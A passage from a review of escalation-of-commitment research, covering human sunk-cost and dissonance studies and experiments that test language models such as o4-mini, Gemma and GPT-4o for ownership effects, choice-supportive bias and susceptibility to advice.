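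Negrini and colleagues also gave the same people both a hypothetical story and a real task. Białek and colleagues report that participants honored sunk costs in the story, but in the task they became less willing to continue after spending more. People's answers about a hypothetical business case may not reliably predict how they act with their own money.

### Whether the choice has to be free

*Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996) used 257 undergraduates to test whether escalation depends on free choice, as dissonance theorists would expect. Earlier researchers had proposed that people escalate only when they chose the course of action, are responsible for its outcome and get a bad result. In the experiment, responsibility and bad results contributed to escalation, but escalation could occur without them.

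In 2024 David Vaidis, Willem Sleegers and colleagues also cast doubt on the broader claim about choice when they repeated the classic essay experiment with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. Some participants wrote an essay against their own opinion after the experimenters stressed that they were free to refuse. Others were given little choice about writing one, and a third group freely wrote an essay on a neutral topic. Dissonance theory predicts that the first group's opinions will move furthest toward the essay's position. The first two groups' opinions did not differ significantly, although people who had argued against their own opinion ended up closer to the essay's position than the neutral group.

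People may persuade themselves by producing arguments, whether or not they volunteered to produce them. That would fit the suspicion about the written justifications in Staw's experiment. It doesn't rule out an effect of choice on investment, because the essay experiments involved no failing division and no second sum of money to spend. But it removes some of the support that escalation researchers have drawn from those experiments.

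### Continuing because someone else has paid

Other people's sunk costs sometimes influence people's decisions, so escalation doesn't require ownership. Christopher Olivola (2018) called this the interpersonal sunk-cost effect. Białek and colleagues describe an example in which people were more willing to keep eating a bland cake because someone else had put time, effort and money into it. The eater has no earlier decision to justify, but stopping might still seem wasteful, or rude to the baker.

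*Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* tested actual effort instead of imagined scenarios about cakes. In the first of its two preregistered experiments, people were more likely to persist after investing effort themselves, even though the task was designed so that stopping wasted nothing. In the second, people persisted more after a partner had invested effort. People also persisted more when they believed the partner could see their decision, which the researchers had not predicted.

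These findings show that a person can persist out of consideration for someone else. Ownership may also contribute, but measuring how much would require an experiment that compares persistence after one's own effort with persistence after an equal amount of a partner's.

In *Social and Reputational Drivers of Sunk-Cost Sensitivity*, Mattei (2026) argues that social pressure contributes more to the sunk-cost effect than cognitive bias does. Across three preregistered studies, people persisted to protect their reputations and relationships, and escalation faded when there was no audience or obligation.

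People can gain a valuable reputation by persisting with a failing project. In experiments by Dorison and colleagues, which involved 3,888 people in total, observers entrusted 29% more money to decision-makers who had escalated. The observers had some reason to do so, because people who escalated later returned 15% more money. Persisting was therefore some evidence of reliability, though it may be a wasteful way to show it.

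Dorison and colleagues found as much escalation in private as in public, while Mattei reports that it fades without an audience. The results may differ because the audiences did. People may care more about letting down a partner who has worked on the project than about looking inconsistent to strangers. Neither result fits well with the idea that people escalate purely from a private need to have been right.

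### What happens when someone else takes over

If people escalate only when they made the first decision, the obvious remedy is to have someone else make the second. Banks, for example, could ask a different officer to decide whether to extend a failing loan. In Staw's experiment, this would have reduced the average investment in the failing division from $13.0 million to $9.4 million.

Later evidence is less encouraging. The mixed result in FORRT's record comes from a 2022 study of this remedy by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt. Their first experiment found no evidence of "temporal stability", that is, of the benefit lasting over time. The benefit might not last because a successor who approves another payment has also made a decision, which may be going badly by the next review.

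Research on other people's sunk costs suggests that replacing the decision-maker may also fail if the successor feels close to them and takes on their commitment. For instance, a protégé who owes their career to the person who chose design A may find it hard to cancel the design, and so may a successor who liked it from the start. To make the remedy work, an organization should probably choose someone who had no stake in the first decision and no strong liking for the plan.

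Newcomers also make mistakes. In the Konstanz game, people without responsibility for the first investment were quicker to leave good hands as well as bad ones. For example, when a hand that the player liked at the outset now has a 50% chance of losing, staying is worth 150 points and quitting 100, so the player should stay. The coefficients from the second experiment imply that people in this position stay about 87% of the time if they made the first investment themselves, 75% if the "Maximize" adviser made it and 70% if the "Random" adviser did. Changing the decision-maker therefore helps most when the project is failing, and may lead to a worse decision when the project has only had a temporary setback.

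### Judging the decision instead of the result

Another remedy is to leave the owner in charge but change what reviewers judge. Suppose the manager of design A expects reviewers to judge only whether the program worked. Abandoning A means admitting failure now, while spending another $4,000 on it gives a 30% chance of success. If reviewers instead judge whether the manager compared the available designs carefully, the manager can easily defend switching to B but not paying for A out of stubbornness.

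Itamar Simonson and Staw compared several ways of reducing escalation in 1992 and reported that this one, known as process accountability, worked. Almost three decades later, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tried to reproduce the finding with materials and a procedure as close to the original as possible. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* quotes them as saying that their first experiment did not show the original effects. They then ran a second experiment with an even stronger difference in accountability, and FORRT records the replication as a whole as a failure. The reasoning behind the remedy is still sound, but there is little experimental evidence that it makes managers abandon a failing project sooner.

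## Experiments that cast a language model as decision-maker or adviser

Several researchers have tested language models by casting them as managers or advisers in business stories. Barkett and colleagues ran four such experiments, with 6,500 trials in total, all on OpenAI's o4-mini from April 2025. They cast the model as an investor, an adviser, one of two partners and a vice-president in trouble. It hardly escalated its commitment at all in some roles and almost always did in others. Only the investor experiment compares a model that made a decision with one that inherited it.

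### The model as investor

The investor study follows Staw's case closely. The responsible model makes both investments, the first $10 million and the later $20 million. It owns the first decision in two ways, because it made the choice (actual authorship) and because the prompt reminds it of that choice (stated ownership). The prompt also puts its job at risk. The comparison model plays a newcomer who makes only the second investment. Each combination of role and result had 500 trials, and these are the average amounts that went to the division with the original investment:

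| Who made the first decision | After bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |
| Ownership effect | −$0.53 million | +$0.22 million |
| Ownership effect among Staw's students | +$3.6 million | +$0.8 million |

Self-justification predicts that a decision-maker will give a failing division much more money after choosing the first investment itself, as Staw found. The model instead gave the division about half a million dollars less when the first investment was its own. That is under 3% of the budget, but the answers varied so little from trial to trial that chance is a very unlikely explanation. The $0.22 million difference after good results could easily be chance (p = 0.096). The model never gave the failing division more than $8 million when it had made the first investment, but it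 gave as much as $12 million in at least one trial when it had not.

The division's past performance affected the model's allocation far more than who had chosen the division. The model gave a successful division $9 million to $10 million more than a failing one, whereas Staw's students gave more to failing divisions. Barkett and colleagues call the model's behavior "rational divestment", which is probably too generous because, as critics of Staw's case pointed out, the case doesn't contain enough information to determine which division deserves the money. Following the recent trend, as the model did, is sensible, but nobody can tell from the case whether $4.65 million was a better answer than $8 million.

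### Other differences between the owner and the newcomer

The responsible model chose its division after reading ten years of financial figures, but the experimenters chose the newcomer's division at random. This difference could produce a gap in funding even if ownership had no effect. Suppose o4-mini always picks Consumer Products, and gives a failing Consumer Products $4.6 million and a failing Industrial Products $5.8 million, whoever made the first investment. Responsible models would then give an average of $4.6 million. Newcomers would give an average of $5.2 million, because half of them would inherit each division. Responsible models would seem to be harder on their own choice, even though newcomers would give Consumer Products the same amount.

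The bias could also run the other way. If the model picked a division because it rated that division's prospects higher, it should give that division more money later, as the prior-preference theory predicts for people. The published averages combine the two divisions, so they don't show which way the bias ran. An experimenter could remove it by giving each newcomer the division that a responsible model had just chosen.

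The job threat is a more serious problem. Instead of collecting signatures, as Staw did with his students, Barkett and colleagues warned the responsible model that senior management was watching closely and that its job depended on sound judgment. They did not warn the newcomer. A worried human executive might defend the first investment, but the phrase "sound judgment" in a business case may prompt a language model to cut losses, as business textbooks recommend. If so, the threat could hide a tendency to defend the decision, or produce the small reversal by itself.

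The newcomer's prompt isn't neutral either, because it includes a sentence stating that senior management hired the newcomer out of dissatisfaction with the previous leadership of research and development. That should make newcomers quicker to abandon a predecessor's failing division, yet they gave it slightly more than the owners did. After good results, the sentence is rather confusing, because the predecessor's choice has turned out well.

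The adapted case keeps Staw's two divisions and, for the newcomer, his dates of 1967 and 1972, so a model trained on a lot of text about management research may recognize the story and the mistake it illustrates. Such a model could avoid escalating here and still escalate in an unfamiliar situation.

These problems make the reversal hard to interpret, but they cast less doubt on the more basic finding that the model showed nothing like the effect Staw found, even though it had made the first choice and the prompt reminded it of this.

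### The model as adviser

In the next study, the model plays a financial consultant. The company's vice-president has already invested $10 million in one division, and the prompt makes clear that the consultant had no part in that decision. After five years of good or bad results, the vice-president asks for advice on a plan for another $20 million. In half of the trials, the plan is to reinvest in the same division. In the other half, it is to switch to the other one. Barkett and colleagues report how often the model gave its "support":

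| Results of the first investment | The vice-president plans to reinvest | The vice-president plans to switch |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 5.6% | 85.8% |
| Bad | 0.0% | 12.6% |

In 500 trials, the adviser never supported reinvesting in a failing division, and it supported reinvesting in a successful division only 5.6% of the time. As an investor, the same model gave successful divisions more than 70% of the money. Because the adviser rejected nearly every plan to reinvest, even in successful divisions, we can learn little from its rejection of plans to reinvest in failing ones.

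The explanation may be that Barkett and colleagues use "support" in two ways. In some sentences, it means agreeing with the vice-president's plan. In that sense, the adviser gave bad advice, since it usually approved of leaving a successful division and opposed leaving a failing one in 87.4% of trials. Elsewhere, they add up all four cells and report that the model "supported escalation" in 26% of cases (520 of 2,000). But in 492 of those 520 cases the vice-president wanted to switch, so agreeing with the plan would have been the opposite of escalation.

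Support might instead mean recommending the original division, whatever the vice-president wants. Three of the four figures would then make sense, because the adviser would mostly recommend staying with a success and leaving a failure. The 5.6% would still be strange, because the adviser would have to turn against a successful division whenever the vice-president favored it.

The scoring may have counted support only when the adviser recommended more money for the original division than the vice-president had proposed, which would also explain all four figures. If the vice-president already planned to reinvest there, the adviser would have little room to go higher, so the rate would be close to zero after both good and bad results. The adviser would often recommend more when the vice-president planned to leave a successful division. This is only a guess, but if it is right, the 0 out of 500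 is almost no evidence about whether the model escalates.

Even with a clear measure, the study couldn't show whether owners defend decisions more than advisers do, because the investor study records dollar amounts and the adviser study records yes-or-no answers. The adviser also never has a decision of its own to defend. A better experiment would have both roles allocate the same $20 million and would include an adviser who had recommended the first investment. If self-justification is at work, this adviser should be slower to give up on the division than one who arrived later.

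Small changes to an advisory role can affect a model's answers. *Who Does What?* (2026), a study of the roles that people give to models in decision-making, found that predictions differed significantly between a "second opinion" role, in which a fictional doctor had supplied a negative assessment, and a "judge" role, in which a fictional AI model had supplied it. The role and the source changed together, so either could be responsible. Experimenters who want to vary ownership therefore need to keep the rest of the role the same.

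### Two models deciding together

People often make investment decisions in groups, and Barkett and colleagues wondered whether a single reply gives a model enough time to become committed. They had two models exchange three rounds of messages before a decision. Every trial used the version of the case with responsibility for the earlier decision and bad results. The models were either peers who had to decide jointly or a vice-president who decided and an assistant who could only advise.

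The peers escalated in 249 of 251 trials (99.2%), and the vice-presidents in 115 of 249 (46.2%). In the investor study, by contrast, a responsible model on its own never gave its failing division more than $8 million of the $20 million. If escalation here means giving the failing division more than half of the money, talking to an assistant raised the rate from zero to 46.2%.

The amounts of money are less certain than the escalation rates. The results table gives the average share for Consumer Products as 46.2% under the hierarchy and 99.2% for the peers, which are exactly the escalation rates. These would average 72.8%, but the table gives an overall share of 48.7%, so the escalation rates seem to have been entered in the wrong column. A chi-square test on the trial counts, with the usual correction for small tables, gives 174.77, which matches the published value. The peers therefore probably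 did escalate far more often than the vice-presidents, but how much money they gave to the failing division is unknown.

No pair in the study inherited the first decision, so ownership may have nothing to do with the peers' behavior. Two peers who must agree on a plan may settle on the existing one because it is the easiest to agree on. Or one model may propose reinvesting in its first message, and both may then repeat the proposal for three rounds. Barkett and colleagues suggest that building consensus can reinforce a poor decision, which could happen just as easily with a predecessor's decision. If pairs that inherit the investment also continue in 99% of trials, the cause is the discussion.

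### The vice-president with a failing division

The last of the four studies produced the most escalation by a single model. Its scenario involved a vice-president of finance whose stock options, reputation and family finances were all tied to a declining division. The model had to divide $50 million between this division and a rival that was gaining momentum. It gave the declining division an average of 68.95%, or about $34.5 million, and at least 60% in nearly all of the 2,000 trials.

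The prompt told the model about its character's long attachment to the division, but the model made no first decision itself, so this is stated ownership combined with a role with stakes. Barkett and colleagues did not test a prompt without the attachment. They compared the average allocation with an even split, but an unattached executive might not split the money evenly. The newcomers in the investor study gave a failing division only about 26%. If an unattached vice-president did the same, the full effect of the prompt would be larger than the comparison with 50% suggests.

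That still wouldn't show how much of the effect comes from ownership, because the stock options are a reason to save the division no matter who championed it. Removing the personal details one at a time could show which of them matter.

The 2,000 trials also contain less information than one would expect from so many. The 25th percentile and the median are both 64.61%, while the 75th percentile and the maximum are both 83.60%. At least a quarter of the trials therefore gave exactly the lower figure, and at least another quarter gave exactly the higher one. The model may have given few other answers. Barkett and colleagues counted 1,432 trials between 60% and 74% and 517 above 75%. If every trial in the first group were 64.61% and every trial in the second 83.60%, the average would be about 69%, which is what they found.

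The model seems to have kept giving the same two answers. An executive would be unlikely to ask for 64.61% of a budget, and some figure in the materials may have determined the answer. Repeating the prompt shows that the answers are stable, but not that they would hold for another company, character or model.

### Acting out a character

A model could produce this result without any tendency to defend its own decisions. The prompt describes a proud executive with a great deal to lose and has the model weigh the choice "as a leader confronting sunk costs, reputation management, and long-term professional identity". The model may be working out what such a person would do and writing that down, just as a novelist given this prompt would probably have the vice-president fight for the division.

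*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) provides evidence that models sometimes behave differently when the prompt names the psychology experiment they are in. Bose repeated several classic experiments on open models, naming the experiment in some prompts and presenting it as a routine task in others. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, a participant has to match the lengths of lines after everyone else in the room has given the same wrong answer. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never went along with the group when the prompt didn't name the experiment, but it did so 83.3% of the time when the prompt named it and used the textbook task.

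In some of these replies, the model stated the correct answer and then gave the group's answer anyway. This looks more like playing the part of a participant than giving in to pressure. But naming the experiment made practically no difference to the two Llama models Bose tested, so it is unclear whether o4-mini responds to such cues.

Descriptions of a character can have an even stronger effect. In another of the experiments, an agent did or didn't do the model a favor before making a costly request. The model agreed every time when its prompt began with a sentence describing it as warm and cooperative, and almost never when the sentence described it as skeptical and independent. The favor, whose effect the experiment was meant to test, made no difference in either case. Bose concludes that such an experiment measures the persona and not the effect, and adds that the model may be treating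 the sentence as an instruction. The vice-president's prompt spends far more than one sentence describing a character.

Experimenters can test for role-play directly. After the model has allocated the money as the vice-president, they can ask it, outside the role, which division would be the better investment for the company. If it names the rival division, it understood the figures but overrode them to stay in character. They can also ask another copy of the model to predict, in the third person, what this vice-president will do. If the prediction is also about 69%, self-justification isn't needed to explain the result.

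The behavior could do harm even if it were role-play, because developers often give agents a character and a goal, and an agent playing a loyal champion of a product can waste real money on it. But the remedy would then be to change the prompt, not to keep the agent away from its own past decisions, since the model never made the vice-president's past decisions.

### Money already spent, with no owner in view

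Another of Bose's experiments suggests that the words "sunk costs" in the vice-president's prompt were not enough to cause the escalation. Bose gave gpt-oss-120B short business cases in which it had to continue or abandon a project, with or without a sentence about earlier investment. There were twelve conditions with 160 responses each. Some named the experiment, and some gave the model a cooperative or skeptical character. The sentence about earlier investment made no difference to how often the model continued in nine conditions, and a difference of at most 1.9 percentage points in the rest. In people, past investment raises the rate of continuing by about 35 points, according to the earlier research that Bose uses for comparison.

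However, the cases made the right choice very easy by stating outright that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. If those statements are true, the company has no reason to continue, whatever it has already spent. The result shows that past spending didn't override an explicit forecast. Real projects usually lack such a forecast, as did Staw's case, where people had to decide for themselves whether a division would recover. The 35 points also come from people who read different materials, so we don't know how people would have answered these cases.

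A 2026 assessment by Pagliaro, cited by Bose, also found weak to negligible sunk-cost effects in all eight models it covered.

Neither study varies who made the earlier investment, so neither can show an effect of ownership. They are still relevant to theories that don't depend on ownership. If models disliked waste or took risks to escape a loss as people do, mentioning the lost money should have made some difference, at least where the forecast left room for doubt. The vice-president also seems not to have escalated merely because the prompt mentioned sunk costs. His personal stakes are a more likely explanation, although o4-mini and gpt-oss-120B are different models and could respond differently to the same wording.

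### Changing only who made the decision

An older experiment in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* comes closest to the ideal comparison. It contains 1,000 pairs of cases on escalation of commitment across 200 management scenarios. One case in each pair attributes a questionable decision to the model, and the other attributes the same decision to an independent actor. The model answers each case in a separate conversation, choosing one of eleven options from 0% to 100% for how strongly it intends to change the decision. The model never actually made the decision, so the experiment tests only the effect of being told that it did.

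The score for each pair is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one, with the options numbered from 1 to 11. Suppose a model's intention to change someone else's decision is 90%, which is option 10, and its intention to change its own is 80%, which is option 9. The score is then (10 − 9) / 10 = 0.1. A positive score means that the model holds on to its own decision more. These are the average scores of the 20 models, all of which date from 2024 or earlier:

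| Range of scores | Models |
|---|---|
| 0.15 to 0.17 | GPT-4o mini (0.17), Llama 3.1 70B (0.15), Mistral Large (0.15) |
| 0.09 to 0.12 | GPT-4o (0.12), GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.12), Gemini 1.5 Flash (0.11), Gemma 2 27B (0.11), Claude 3 Haiku (0.10), Llama 3.1 405B (0.09) |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | Mistral Small (0.08), Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.07), Gemma 2 9B (0.07), WizardLM-2 8x22B (0.05) |
| 0.00 to 0.04 | Qwen2.5 72B (0.04), Llama 3.1 8B (0.03), Phi-3.5 (0.03), Llama 3.2 1B (0.02), Yi-Large (0.02), Llama 3.2 3B (0.00), WizardLM-2 7B (0.00) |

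The average score is about 0.07, compared with 0.01 for a program that chose options at random. For a model that answers near the top of the scale, 0.07 is less than one step. The effect is small, but no model clearly showed the opposite effect. Some low scores may reflect confusion more than fairness. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, failed to choose any option in a third of the benchmark's tests.

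These models strongly preferred change on two other tests in the benchmark, so they did not resist change in general. Attributing a decision to them seems to have made them slightly less likely to change it. But all of the escalation cases present evidence against the decision, so they can't show whether the models were defending a mistake or favoring any decision attributed to them.

In a related test from the same benchmark, Malberg and colleagues gave the model a proposal of its own, along with arguments against it, and asked how many of the arguments were relevant. In one version, the model had already decided in favor of the proposal, and in the other it was still deciding. GPT-4o scored 0.00, so on average the difference didn't affect it. But Gemma 2 9B scored 0.72, and Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B both scored 0.69, so they dismissed far more of the arguments when told they had already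 decided. Telling a model that the matter is settled can evidently have a very different effect from just attributing a decision to it.

### The same cases on newer models

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, repeated five of the escalation cases on seven newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model answered each version ten times. The average score was −0.070, and negative for all seven models, which would suggest that newer models are slightly more willing to change a decision when it is their own. With only five cases, however, the result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.197).

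A sign error would explain this result rather well. The original benchmark subtracts the answer in the second version of a case from the answer in the first, while Kraishan subtracts the first from the second. Each case also has a setting of +1 or −1, meant to ensure that a positive score always indicates the human bias. Kraishan applied these settings as the benchmark specifies them, but they were designed for the original order of subtraction. With the order reversed, they would turn human-like biases into negative scores.

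The results for the other biases fit this explanation:

| Bias | Average score on the 2024 models | Average score on the newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation of commitment | +0.07 | −0.07 |
| Confirmation bias | +0.15 | −0.14 |
| Framing | +0.41 | −0.34 |
| Loss aversion | +0.33 | −0.59 |
| Availability | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Anchoring | +0.39 | +0.16 |

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, is the exception. The benchmark also uses a different formula for it, measuring distance from that number instead of a simple difference between answers, so reversing the order would not necessarily change its sign. Kraishan suggests instead that training on human preferences has pushed newer models past neutrality. That could happen, but it would be quite a coincidence if it reversed five biases and not the one with a different formula.

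Kraishan divides by the full length of the scale, so an effect of 0.07, whatever its sign, is a difference of about 7 percentage points in how strongly a model intends to change the decision. If the sign is wrong, the newer models are less inclined to change their own decisions by about that much, and the old result also holds for them. Letting the models reason for longer did not reliably change the effect.

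A small tendency to keep one's own decisions would contradict the small reversal in the investor study. The threat to the owner's job could explain the disagreement, since only the investor study includes one. An experimenter could test this by adding the same warning about sound judgment to both versions of the benchmark's cases. If the warning makes models more willing to change decisions the text attributes to them, but not those it attributes to someone else, it could also have produced the reversal in o4-mini.

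## Experiments that let a model revise its own earlier answer

In a simpler kind of experiment, the model answers a factual question, then receives advice and a chance to change its answer. This avoids two problems with most of the business cases, where the experimenters wrote the decision that the model had supposedly made and nobody could say which choice was right. Here the first answer is the model's own, and the experimenters can calculate how much the advice should have influenced the model.

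### A question, an answer and some advice

Kumaran and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind, mainly on Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. First, the model chose between two possible latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. It was right about three-quarters of the time. The researchers measured its confidence using the probabilities it assigned to the options "a" and "b" when it answered. They rescaled these so that answers with 80% confidence would be right roughly 80% of the time. The conversation contained no record of the confidence, so the model couldn't look it up later.

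A second message then described advice from another, fictional language model. The message gave the adviser's accuracy, which ranged from 50% (the same as guessing) to 100%. The adviser agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or had its answer replaced with "xx". Gemma's first answer either stayed visible in its earlier turn or was also replaced with "xx". This made 36 versions of each question, and Gemma answered 2,000 questions in every version.

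It changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when it could see the answer and in 32.5% when it couldn't. The average hides a lot of variation:

| Advice | Changed a visible answer | Changed a hidden answer |
|---|---|---|
| Disagrees | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| Masked | 0% | about 12% |
| Agrees | 0% | close to 0% |

(The other published figures imply the 12%.) Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by an average of 21 percentage points. This is choice-supportive bias, which is greater confidence in an option because one has already chosen it. The larger Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview (an early OpenAI reasoning model) also had this bias, changing visible answers less often than hidden ones by 17, 15 and 25 percentage points respectively.

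To test whether Gemma was only copying its earlier turn, the researchers gave it a very easy task, picking the even number out of two, and in some trials replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer in 74.5% of trials, compared with 8.8% for its real answer. So it was still reading the question, and it usually didn't defend a prefilled answer that was obviously wrong. The researchers also tested whether the bias arose because models rely more on the conversation than on what they learned in training. They invented 400 cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt. The bias remained, and Gemma changed 17.2% of visible answers and 33.2% of hidden ones.

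### When the same answer belongs to another model

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether ownership matters by telling Gemma that the first answer came from another model. The bias disappeared. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of trials when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the original experiment, the second message pointed Gemma to "your original answer" above. In the control, it described "the original answer to the question which was provided by another LLM", of similar size to Gemma. The researchers list no other changes, and the control message still refers to the answer as "above", so the answer seems to have stayed in the assistant turn where Gemma had produced it. If so, its position and actual authorship were the same in both experiments, and the difference in results came from what Gemma was told about whose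 answer it was.

Two things make this less conclusive. First, the control message includes a statement that the other model's accuracy "is unknown", while the original has no statement about the accuracy of Gemma's own answer. Unknown accuracy is a reason to ignore an answer, whoever gave it. Second, a label may cancel the effect of position even if it can't produce the bias by itself. Testing this would require putting the answer in a user message and labeling it as Gemma's own.

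*Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) compares more conditions. The model's recorded first answer appears either in its own previous turn or in a user message that attributes it to another participant. In each case, the model sees either the full reasoning or only the final letter. Another version replaces the answer with filler of the same length. These comparisons can separate the effect of having an answer on record from the effect of reading a persuasive argument for it. But where the answer appears and whose it is said to be still change together, so the experiment can't settle the question that Gemma's control leaves open.

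### What the word "your" does

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, come closer to testing stated ownership by itself. They asked eight models to judge 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then presented each dilemma again with a line such as "Note that your previous answer was X". X was always a position the model had not favored and had never given as its answer, and no earlier assistant turn contained it. In other versions, the line attributed the same position to the user or to another AI.

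The researchers counted how often the model came to rate the planted position as more likely than its original favorite. Three models did so very often when the position was supposedly their own:

| Model | Its own previous answer | The user's | Another AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 61% |

In the other five models, the gap between "own" and "another AI" was much smaller, from 5 points in GPT-5.4 to 27 in Qwen-3.7-Max, but always in the same direction. Wang and Koch describe these five as newer, which is only roughly right because the group includes Phi-4, released well before DeepSeek-V3.2. Still, GPT-5.4 adopted a false memory of its own answer only 12% of the time, much less often than GPT-4o.

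The sentence about the previous answer includes both "your" and the instruction "Note that", so the researchers tested the two separately on 20 dilemmas. Across four models, removing "your" significantly reduced the effect, but removing "Note that" didn't. GPT-4o adopted the planted answer 81% of the time with the full phrase, but only 24% with "your" alone and 13% with "Note that" alone. For Qwen-3.7-Max, "your" alone was enough to produce the effect.

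Next, the models that had adopted a planted position read an argument for their original view. Most gave up the new position, but seven models kept it in 26% to 47% of cases, and Qwen-2.5 kept it in 86%. Persistence didn't detectably depend on who had supposedly held the position first. GPT-4o, for example, kept it in about 24% of cases under all three labels. Telling a model that a position was its own apparently makes it more likely to adopt the position, but doesn't make it defend the position any harder afterward. However, each label was tested on different dilemmas, because only those where the model had adopted the position were included. GPT-4o adopted another AI's position only 17% of the time, presumably on dilemmas where it had little objection to that position, so the position may have been easier to keep. This could hide a real effect of ownership on persistence.

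### How a model can be both stubborn and easily swayed

Gemma gives opposing advice far more weight than the advice is worth, even though it is reluctant to change a visible answer.

Suppose Gemma has 75% confidence in answer b, and an adviser with 70% accuracy says a. If b is right, the adviser would say a 30% of the time. If a is right, the adviser would say it 70% of the time. Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to combine a prior belief with new evidence, says:

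New confidence in b = (0.30 × 0.75) / (0.30 × 0.75 + 0.70 × 0.25) = 0.225 / 0.400 = 56%

So confidence should fall by about 19 points, and Gemma should keep b. Kumaran and colleagues found that when the first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have. At that rate, confidence would fall by 48 points to about 27%, and Gemma would switch to a. Advice that agreed with the first answer moved confidence only 1.095 times as far as it should have.

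Now let Gemma see its first answer. Opposing advice still has about twice its proper effect, so confidence falls by 37.5 points. But the sight of its own answer adds 21, which leaves confidence at about 59%. That is very close to the correct 56%, though only because two errors in opposite directions have almost canceled out. (These are average effects, so the sum is only a rough guide to any single question.)

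The overreaction is clearest when the advice is worthless. An ideal reasoner switches only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence, so in a choice between two options, an adviser with 50% accuracy should never change its answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma followed such an adviser more than half the time whenever its own confidence was below 77%, even though its prompt included a statement that 50% is random chance. That threshold rose to 92% for an adviser with 60% accuracy and 96% for one with 70%.

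Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have made models too deferential. This could be part of the explanation, but a model that was only deferential would probably also overreact to agreement, and Gemma hardly did.

The balance between the two errors differs from model to model. Without advice, GPT-4o changed 0.7% of its answers when they were visible and 35.2% when they were hidden. When an adviser disagreed, it changed 83.8% of visible answers and 87.9% of hidden ones. It stuck firmly to its own answer only when nobody challenged it. An agent like this would seldom defend its past decisions against disagreement, and its bigger problem might be dropping good ones.

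### GPT-4o and the essays about Putin

The latitude questions have little to do with the free choice that dissonance theorists study. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) adapted the classic essay experiment to test how free choice affects GPT-4o. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one about the normal distribution. The researchers then announced an unrelated task, told the model to disregard the essay, and asked it to rate Putin on four seven-point scales, including his overall leadership and his impact on Russia.

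Their second experiment had 900 trials. In half, the prompt told GPT-4o that it could freely choose which essay to write, but that the researchers already had plenty of one kind and would find the other more useful. In the rest, the prompt ordered it to write a particular essay. GPT-4o wrote the essay in every trial, so position and actual authorship stayed the same and only the apparent freedom of the decision changed.

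These are the average ratings of Putin, in standard deviations from the overall average:

| | Positive essay | Unrelated essay | Negative essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered to write it | 0.85 | −0.10 | −0.91 |
| Free to choose | 1.24 | 0.01 | −1.08 |

The essays had a large effect either way. Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are* (2025) reports that GPT-4o rated Putin's overall leadership 1.5 points higher after choosing to write the positive essay than after choosing the negative one.

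Free choice made the shift about a third larger for both positive and negative essays. Compared with the unrelated essay, a positive essay raised the rating by 0.95 when the researchers ordered it and by 1.24 when the model was free to choose. A negative essay lowered the rating by 0.81 when ordered and by 1.09 when the model was free to choose. The direct effect of choice, measured by Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group), was 0.98 for positive essays and 0.25 for negative ones. The researchers had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the essays and found that differences in quality didn't explain the effect of choice.

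Lehr and colleagues point out that the overall effects are far larger than any in research on people. But 150 replies from one model are bound to vary less than the opinions of 150 people, so the same shift in opinion produces a larger d.

They conclude that GPT-4o has "some functional analog to the human sense of self", but stress that this doesn't imply consciousness. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object that a model's answers depend on everything in the conversation, whoever wrote it. They repeated the first experiment, which had no orders, and in some trials supplied the essay in the user's message instead of letting the model write it. The ratings still moved toward the essay's position. This also happened when they put all the messages into a single block of text.

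That is good evidence that most of the shift doesn't require authorship. The table shows that about three-quarters of it doesn't require free choice either. But Cummins and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison between choosing and obeying, so the remaining quarter is still unexplained. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues deny that they treated the model as human and present new data that they believe refute the objection.

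Another reason to doubt that the choice effect reflects anything like human dissonance is that the 39-laboratory replication of the essay experiment found no significant effect of free choice in people. GPT-4o therefore matches the textbook account of dissonance better than people do, as we would expect if it is imitating what it has read. The wording of the prompts may also contribute to the effect. A request that mentions both kinds of essay and explains why one is more useful differs from an order in more ways than freedom, and the effect might disappear if both were paraphrased.

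In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) found little sign of defensiveness in four models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Grok-3. They asked each model how far it agreed with 12 claims about health, then showed it its earlier view, a claim contradicting that view, and a source that ranged from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization. A defensive model might move further from the opposing claim, as people sometimes do, but none did so consistently. The models hardly moved on clearly false claims and yielded somewhat on exaggerated ones. Qi and Lerman call this resolving cognitive dissonance, but they didn't vary free choice or ownership, so their results don't bear directly on the dispute about GPT-4o. The phrase "your previous answer" influenced GPT-5.4 much less than GPT-4o, which is a better reason to suspect that the essay effect would also be weaker in newer models.

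### Is the earlier answer evidence?

Someone who sticks to an earlier answer may be trying to look right, or may reasonably assume they had grounds for it. Kumaran and colleagues mention the second possibility, suggesting that a visible answer stands in for the evidence behind it. This is close to Bem's self-perception theory.

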